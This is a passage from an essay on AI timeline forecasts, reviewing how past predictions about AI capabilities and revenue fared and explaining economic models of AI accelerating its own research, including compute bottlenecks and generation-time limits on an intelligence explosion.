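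Narayanan accepts part of this objection, saying in the keynote that the framework applies "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the link with the past. But he doesn't expect self-improvement in a laboratory to transform the economy by itself. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which guarantees the others. A company could announce self-improvement when it had only automated the search for small improvements to a model's design. That is far from replacing the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve AI, and even replacing them wouldn't shorten a ten-year medical trial.

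Narayanan also expects people to stay involved. People can hand a task to AI if they can specify it precisely, but it's harder to specify how to connect tasks and decide which ones matter. This describes office work today well, but it's less convincing as a limit on future systems, because a model that learned on the job could learn that work too.

The rest of the answer is about what people should allow. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI did what its makers intended. Narayanan wants law and politics to prevent it, and considers fully autonomous self-improvement a good target for regulation. But competing companies and countries have strong reasons to let AI do more, so a prediction of slow change that relies on human control is partly a prediction about politics. Governments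 have some leverage because they can require a person to hold the licence, sign the contract and answer for mistakes in court.

Narayanan also argues that many tasks have limits that no intelligence can overcome. The mathematics of chaos, for example, rules out precise weather forecasts a year ahead. Such limits may make superintelligence less impressive than some people imagine, but they do little to slow growth, because building more factories doesn't require such forecasts.

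Even some opponents accept the slower forecast for jobs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and that the labour market wouldn't be a measure of that change.

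### Doubts about ability and doubts about speed

Many people who reject short forecasts do so because they doubt that AI will become capable enough, not because they think the world would respond slowly if it did. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years, which would make AI research much easier without making the models very different in kind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that faster AI research won't necessarily produce systems that master other fields, because developers may need data that only those fields can provide.

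In a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil estimates around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's forecasts are long only by the standards of late 2026, and both men think even a 20% chance calls for serious preparation.

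Doubts about AI's ability don't always imply a long interval, because if progress stalls before AI has a large impact, the interval only starts later. But if progress stalls after AI has added a tenth to GDP, because developers must gather data from one industry after another, the interval could last decades.

Sarma and colleagues report that surveyed AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute some of this 69-year gap to economic deployment. But for the later date, respondents were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Much of the gap probably comes from whether the question was about tasks or occupations, so it's poor evidence about how fast AI will spread.

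Narayanan and Patel disagree more directly about what would happen if AI stopped improving. In 2025 Patel thought that, in that case, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Narayanan thinks today's models are already good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people gradually remove the other barriers.

Machine translation is a rough test of what happens to a job after AI becomes good at it. Narayanan says it was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet about as many people still work as translators. This suggests that AI can match people at a job's central task for years without replacing them. But we can't judge the size of AI's impact from employment alone. There is almost no limit to how much people could usefully translate, so the amount of translation may have grown enormously while the number of translators stayed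 the same.

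## Which forecasts proved too slow and which too fast

Nobody can score a forecast of the interval yet, because the world hasn't been through it. But people on every side have made smaller forecasts whose dates have passed, mostly about what AI would be able to do and sometimes about how much money it would bring in.

### The Olympiad bet

In their 2021 discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event that would soon show which of them had the better picture of AI. They settled on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

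Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Math Olympiad and Christiano gave it 8%, so the win favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of two, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's view by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. But neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano agreed with a reader that it would be unreasonable to start trusting Yudkowsky twice as much. Both forecasts were also too low. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40% and thought it was a good bet, but even 40% was far above either man's figure.

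Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, the abrupt kind that Yudkowsky expects, from 30% to 50%. That is about the shift that one bit of evidence would justify, since one bit doubles the odds and would take 30% to 46%. The same post contains good reasons for a smaller shift. Few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, so a jump there is weak evidence about crowded fields, and the work had little economic value.

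We would have learned much more about the interval from a bet on economic growth. Christiano offered to bet on whether the world economy would grow fast before the end of the world. Under his terms, Yudkowsky could win only once the end looked too close for several more years of growth. Christiano called this "kind of unsatisfying", and they never agreed on a better version.

### Superforecasters and experts

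The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a much larger group, the 169 people who took part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, including four about AI tests.

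| Test | Probability experts gave to what happened | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual outcome more than twice the probability that the other forecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this greatly overstates the evidence, because rapid progress in language models probably caused all four results.

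Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median expert expected 0.6 million tonnes and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, while the actual figure was about 0.01 million. A general distrust of new technology wouldn't lead to both mistakes, so the low forecasts for AI need a more specific explanation.

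Participants may have given too little weight to trends. Individually, they did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend in each quantity, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which helped the algorithm. The scores are little help in deciding whom to believe about the distant future, because the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

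### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026, Todd, who takes part in the institute's later surveys, compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd says their predictions for the next six months would have been pretty accurate if allowed six to 18 months instead.

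| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, 2025 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
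| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current monthly rate | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. The question the researchers answered gave the Millennium Prize Problems as its example. These are seven famous problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them that its AI had found, about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, the median expert gave a 60% chance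 that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040.

The 2054 date is odd even without hindsight. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, reported an earlier median date, 2047, for AI outperforming people at every task, including proving theorems. The two surveys had different respondents, but many people probably answer such questions by picking a number of decades that sounds right for something very hard.

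Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated how exponential growth affects test scores. A score that doubles at regular intervals takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so years of tiny gains can come just before a very large one.

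### How Todd chose the forecasts

Todd began with his March 2025 article on what current trends implied for the end of 2026. About three of its figures were on track, and three or four were too slow. He then turned to the formal forecasts he had made since joining the panel in August 2025, and compared some of them with what other groups had said. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were well above them. He didn't score the groups by a common rule, so his ranking is partly a judgement.

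The choice of what to score, and when, could distort that judgement. Both results that fell outside his ranges were on tests of mathematics or programming, where AI has improved fastest. He published in October 2026, just after the rush of mathematical results, and a review written a year earlier would have been less dramatic. Company leaders also make many loose statements, so the verdict on them depends heavily on which statements a scorer counts.

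Other scorekeepers chose different forecasts and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions. By August it had settled five, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, counts 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 as correct. All these tallies could be fair, because bold claims about products and general intelligence have often failed, while forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low.

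Todd's finding about test scores is probably right, because superforecasters also did worse than experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which set its questions years before anyone knew the answers. He has much less evidence for his verdict on company leaders.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some people did expect too much. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but the deadline passed only about eight months before OpenAI published its solution. Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong would hide that this one was much closer to the real date than the median forecast of the thousand researchers.

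A more important prediction is due now. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's official statement from March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but predicting that it will do so in most disciplines is a much stronger claim.

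The most detailed forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and expressed each result as a pace. At a pace of 65%, progress that takes six and a half months in the scenario takes ten months in reality. Their overall figure was roughly 65% in February 2026, and they revised it to about 75% in July.

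The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Grouping the predictions by category put overall progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of average changed the result about as much as the next five months of data did.

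By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had changed the estimate to a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They now considered their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. Revenue, however, was higher than forecast. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

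*AI 2027* was somewhat too fast but closer to events than most of the forecasts in Todd's review. It described the course its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outdo human programmers was 2030, while the scenario put it in 2027.

### Sixteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since revised its dates several times. Its recent forecasts are for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its April 2025 forecasts used a similar but slightly more demanding milestone.

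| Published | Median date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 to 2028 in the model, 2030 for Lifland | Growth in time horizons, sped up by AI's help with research |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 for Kokotajlo, 2032 for Lifland | A new model in which AI helps research less before coding is fully automatic |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, mid-2030 for Lifland | Faster growth in time horizons and impressive new models |
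| August 2026 | November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland, January 2029 for Halstead | Two new methods that gave similar dates to the old one |

In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. Its makers say that better modelling moved their views more than new evidence did. If changing the equations can move a date by several years, the date isn't very reliable, however carefully people have worked it out.

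New evidence played a larger part in April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's enlarged task collection and added several new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

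Most of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast probably came from the measured trend, and a smaller part from his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Getting from an 80% horizon of an hour and a half to one of three working years takes about 12 doublings. Shortening each doubling by a month and a half saves 18 months. Requiring a horizon of one working year instead of three removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves about another six months. The project's model contains much more than this calculation.

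In August the group added one method that extrapolates revenue and another that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. The agreement is encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Before the group's next update in November, Kokotajlo's median had returned to the range the first model gave 16 months earlier.

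Other forecasters moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) finds that people generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes the later dates in 2025 to disappointment with reasoning models, which had become much better at mathematics and programming without improving nearly as much elsewhere. These revisions were reasonable, but when forecasters all respond to the same few months of news, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that news.

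### The long forecasts that remain

Many experts still expect the broadest milestones to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

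The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The expert medians together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), so the usual summary, "experts expect AGI in 2050", overstates their confidence.

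The question is also about what a panel will agree on, and that agreement may come later than the event itself. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising an earlier report after a reader found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

The same survey included a short-term question about the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to both forecasts.

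The experts' next forecast, a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, is hard to reconcile with any measured trend. The horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours required about 2.4 doublings. Even if each took seven months, as in the older and slower trend, AI would get there in the second half of 2027. A date of 2030 implies a doubling time of about 20 months. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to the trend, reversing the order of the two groups in the 2022 tournament.

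This record is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is also too late, but the date could still be right. The milestone covers every non-physical occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate could delay it for years after AI had transformed the others. The panel also expects large effects much sooner. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would have changed society about as much as electricity did, and another 35% chance that it would have changed society more, on the level of agriculture or the rise of humans.

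### Benchmarks against the economy

Forecasts about the whole economy have done better than forecasts about AI itself. In December 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI published *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, with a probability for each. It expected rapid technical progress and modest economic effects.

| Prediction for 2026 | Confidence | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Five large technology companies invest over $500 billion | 75% | Four of them plan roughly $700 billion |
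| OpenAI earns $30 billion and Anthropic $15 billion | 80% | Their combined annual rate reached $100 billion by July |
| AI can complete 20-hour software tasks half the time | 55% | Up to 27 hours by November |
| US output in the third quarter is no more than 3.5% above a year earlier | 90% | No large effect of AI on GDP by October |

The investment figure comes from companies' plans as recorded in April by AI Prophecy Index, a site that uses AI to help score predictions. The newsletter correctly predicted the direction of investment and revenue but greatly underestimated the amounts. At the revenue rate it had reached by September, Anthropic would earn its full 2026 target in less than three months. The GDP prediction, by contrast, needed no adjustment, and Todd reports that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

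This doesn't mean that people understand the economics of AI better than the technology, because somebody who had never heard of AI could have made the same growth prediction. In the ten years before the newsletter's forecast, US growth had exceeded 3.5% only during the recovery from Covid. Revenue of $100 billion is also about a thousandth of world output, so AI companies could have earned twice what anyone expected without visibly changing the total.

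Revenue is probably the most informative of these measures, because it shows what customers will pay and can be compared with the size of the economy. AI revenue has now passed $100 billion a year without explosive economic growth, which favours a slow takeoff by a factor of 3 on Christiano's revenue test. That is a larger shift than the Olympiad bet produced towards a fast takeoff, though it depends on an assumption that Christiano's critics reject.

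Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, sees revenue as a sign of friction too. In a discussion there, he called the figures crazily high for such a young technology and crazily low for models as capable as their test scores suggest. Lifland thought difficulties in particular businesses should carry little weight compared with such fast growth. Both observations can be true, since revenue can grow very quickly and still be a small part of what the technology could earn.

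### Errors of date and errors of pace

When AI capabilities arrive sooner than forecasters expected, the interval between AI having a large impact and transforming the world may or may not be shorter than they thought. Suppose somebody expects the large impact in eight years and the transformation in 18, an interval of ten years. If both events come five years sooner than expected, the interval is still ten years. If everything happens at twice the expected speed, the large impact comes after four years and the transformation after nine, so the interval shrinks to five.

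Comparing one prediction with one outcome can't show whether a forecast had the wrong pace or the wrong starting point. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's first grading, the speed-up that AI brings to AI software research was advancing at only 17% of the pace they had predicted. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that this was mainly because they had overestimated the initial speed-up. It had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. Todd's errors look more like errors of pace, because he had expected progress to slow partway towards its earlier trend.

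When a forecast proves too slow or too fast, the error applies only to what was forecast. If AI's abilities grow twice as fast as expected, the work that depends on better models takes less time, but a twelve-year medical trial still takes twelve years. Accurate predictions of test scores are therefore a better reason to trust someone's view of the next model than their view of how quickly hospitals or factories will change.

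The record also can't show whether progress will speed up sharply once AI does most AI research. Newman wrote that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a more complicated course make much the same predictions for the period before very capable AI arrives. Lifland thought this went too far and expected useful evidence earlier, though he worried that people wouldn't act on it because it wouldn't be conclusive. In February 2026, Lifland's median time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one. These forecasts are among the most important for the interval, but they have no track record.

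Researchers have started to ask more direct questions. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate and how this would affect society. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but repeated surveys could eventually produce a record relevant to the interval. The 2022 tournament also included questions about employment in rich countries and the share of US output that comes from software. Those questions resolve in 2030, when the interval could already be over if the shortest forecasts are right.

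## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Forecasts of what will happen once AI does most AI research rely on mathematical models. Nearly all of these models describe the same loop, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides into two steps. First, AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the workforce that improves AI. Second, the larger workforce builds better systems. Other technologies have similar loops. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on older ones, and the chip industry has grown quickly without runaway growth. Because a loop doesn't guarantee runaway growth, researchers use the models to estimate whether each round of progress would come sooner than the one before.

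### The growth equation

Economists already had an equation for research. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how new ideas drive economic growth, and several groups have since applied it to AI:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computation. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large works only ten times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency takes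 2^β times as long as the last, or 1.4 times as long if β is 0.5.

A fixed human workforce therefore makes slower and slower progress. AI changes this because efficiency also determines how many AI researchers a company can run. If the company has a fixed stock of chips, C, and AI does all the research, then L = C × A. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down by a factor of 2^β. Putting C × A in place of L gives

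rate of improvement in A = constant × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling now takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the doublings speed up. At r = 1.3, each takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.7, each takes about 1.23 times as long. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| | r = 1.3 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
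| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten, a gain of about 1,000 times | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

At r = 1.3, infinitely many doublings would take a total of only 5.3 years, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after that time. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Some limit that the equation leaves out would constrain growth before then.

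The cases differ much less at the start. An eightfold gain takes 2.5 years at r = 1.3 and 3.7 years at r = 0.7. Over a few years, the length of the first doubling may matter as much as r. A loop that eventually fizzles out could still change AI enormously if it starts fast enough.

Davidson worked through an example of that first doubling for his 2023 model. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. The example assumes that by the time AGI exists, a doubling takes 100 times as many, or 4 million. A developer that had trained an AGI could use a tenth of the computing power used for training to run perhaps 100 million copies of it. Dividing 4 million researcher-years among 100 million copies gives a doubling time of about two weeks, though Davidson put it at roughly a month.

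That calculation leaves out crowding. The AI workforce is 5,000 times as large as the human one, but if λ is 0.5, it does only about 71 times as much research. If a doubling needs 100 times as much research as before, even after allowing for crowding, the AI workforce takes 2.8 years, longer than the human researchers took at the start. Nobody has measured λ for a workforce of 100 million, so both answers are consistent with the model.

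### Estimates of the returns to research

Many economists use the letter r for a different number, λ ÷ β, which is how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. This ratio and the exponent both pass 1 where λ equals β, but they differ everywhere else. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and λ ÷ β is 1.6. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is still 1.3 but λ ÷ β is 4. Comparing published values of r without checking the definition can be very misleading.

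*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of these returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and fall on both sides of it. Researchers also have only rough measures of how much effort went into AI software and how much the software improved.

A newer estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), puts the returns for efficiency at 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If AI did all the research and β were 0.3, returns of 1.07 would make each doubling about 1% shorter than the last. The low end of the interval would make each doubling 12% longer than the last, and the high end would make it 27% shorter.

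Tadepalli ran many simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced an intelligence explosion from software alone. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about one input, the current rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could narrow the range of estimates considerably by publishing their own figures.

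Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the loop into links and multiply their strengths. The strength of a link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up research by 0.4%. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Past discoveries also affect how quickly researchers make new ones, and if that effect has a strength of 0.7, adding it brings the total to 0.9. Progress can keep speeding up by itself only if the total is above 1. If 1% more capable AI sped up research by 0.8% instead of 0.4%, the total would rise to 1.1.

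In this framework, even fully automated research might not set off Good's intelligence explosion, because the total could still be below 1. An explosion could also start while people still did some of the work, if the links were strong enough to push the total above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation based on AI's reported help to engineers puts the gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15% to a fourfold one. The gain per point has been rising, so they think AI research could cross the threshold soon.

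The interval can be short even if the threshold is not met. The threshold is defined for a fixed number of chips and human researchers, but companies keep adding both, so progress could accelerate for years without meeting it.

### The compute bottleneck

AI research also needs computation for experiments. An automated workforce could think of a million ways to train a model but have enough chips to test only a few hundred. How much this shortage matters depends on how easily careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

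Suppose computation becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies then use about 20% more computation per researcher, σ is about 2, and if they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5. If they keep the same ratio of computation to researchers whatever the prices, σ is zero. The next table shows how much research output rises when labour grows but computation doesn't, if the two start out equally important.

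| σ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Making the workforce a thousand times as large doubles output if σ is 0.5 and raises it 266-fold if σ is 2. Whether automation changes the pace of AI research at all can therefore depend on a fairly small difference in σ.

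*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The baseline model gives σ = 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. At that value, labour could replace computation fairly easily, and an explosion would depend on whether r is above 1, as before.

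Their alternative model uses the number of large experiments researchers can run, instead of the amount of computation. If an idea has to work in the largest models, researchers must test it at close to that size, and these tests become more expensive as models grow, even while chips get cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

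The two answers have opposite implications for an explosion. If σ is below 1, the shortage of computation eventually caps research output, and an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows. But then a fixed team of human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Even when σ = 1, an explosion is less likely than the simple equation suggests. If λ is 0.8, β is 0.5 and computation accounts for half of research input, the exponent drops from 1.3 to 0.9, which is too low for an explosion.

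Neither estimate is reliable. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below 1, with a different way of pricing computation.

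The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will happen in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. This fixed advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the AI workforce keeps growing while the number of tests stays the same. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials, which could show much more directly what a research team achieves with more or less computation.

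### Research that AI can only partly do

Tasks that only people can do may hold research back even if there are plenty of chips. Suppose AI instantly does half the work of a 100-day project, and the rest is as slow as before. The project then takes 50 days, so a team that moves all its effort to the remaining work can finish at most twice as many projects. If AI does nine tenths of the work, the project takes 10 days and the team can finish at most ten times as many. In general, if AI does a share s of the work, the limit is 1/(1 − s) times as many projects.

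The bound assumes that researchers need every task in the same proportion as before. Tadepalli allows them to replace some work that only people can do with more work that AI can do, for example by running many tests in place of some expert judgement. This makes the bound much higher. The right-hand column uses the elasticity of substitution between tasks from Tadepalli's calibration.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest speed-up if tasks can't replace each other | Highest speed-up if σ = 0.61 |
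|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | About 6 |
| 90% | 10 | About 370 |
| 99% | 100 | About 130,000 |

These are upper limits that assume unlimited, free AI labour, so actual speed-ups would be lower. The first column is a safer guide to the next few years, because research teams need time to find out which human tasks they can do without. In both columns, the last few tasks make a large difference near full automation. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the simple bound tenfold.

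Tadepalli also objects to the way the growth equation counts researchers. Because it considers only their total number, it implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could do anything a strong one can. Tadepalli's model therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of that work AI can do per chip.

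Gains in efficiency and gains in capability can't make up for each other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks with less and less computation, but people still slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computation. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. Tadepalli derives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

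This suggests that the supply of AI labour is more likely to limit an explosion than the range of tasks AI can do. But METR's time horizons mostly leave out work that is hard to check, so the estimated capability returns are too high if AI learns that work more slowly than programming.

### The length of each round

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency helped research immediately. But a company has to design, train and test a new AI model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and showed in August 2026 that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

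In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which AIs take over the job of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen within that period.

Now suppose that no step can take less than three months. The steps then take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast, rather than infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. This growth is exponential, so their speed never becomes infinite.

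Larger gains in each round don't remove the limit. Suppose each round takes six months, and AI's capability doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second and grows 16-fold in the third. Its doubling time then falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. This growth is faster than exponential, but capability stays finite because only two rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. If the rounds shrink quickly enough, however, capability can reach infinity in a finite time even if each round adds the same small amount.

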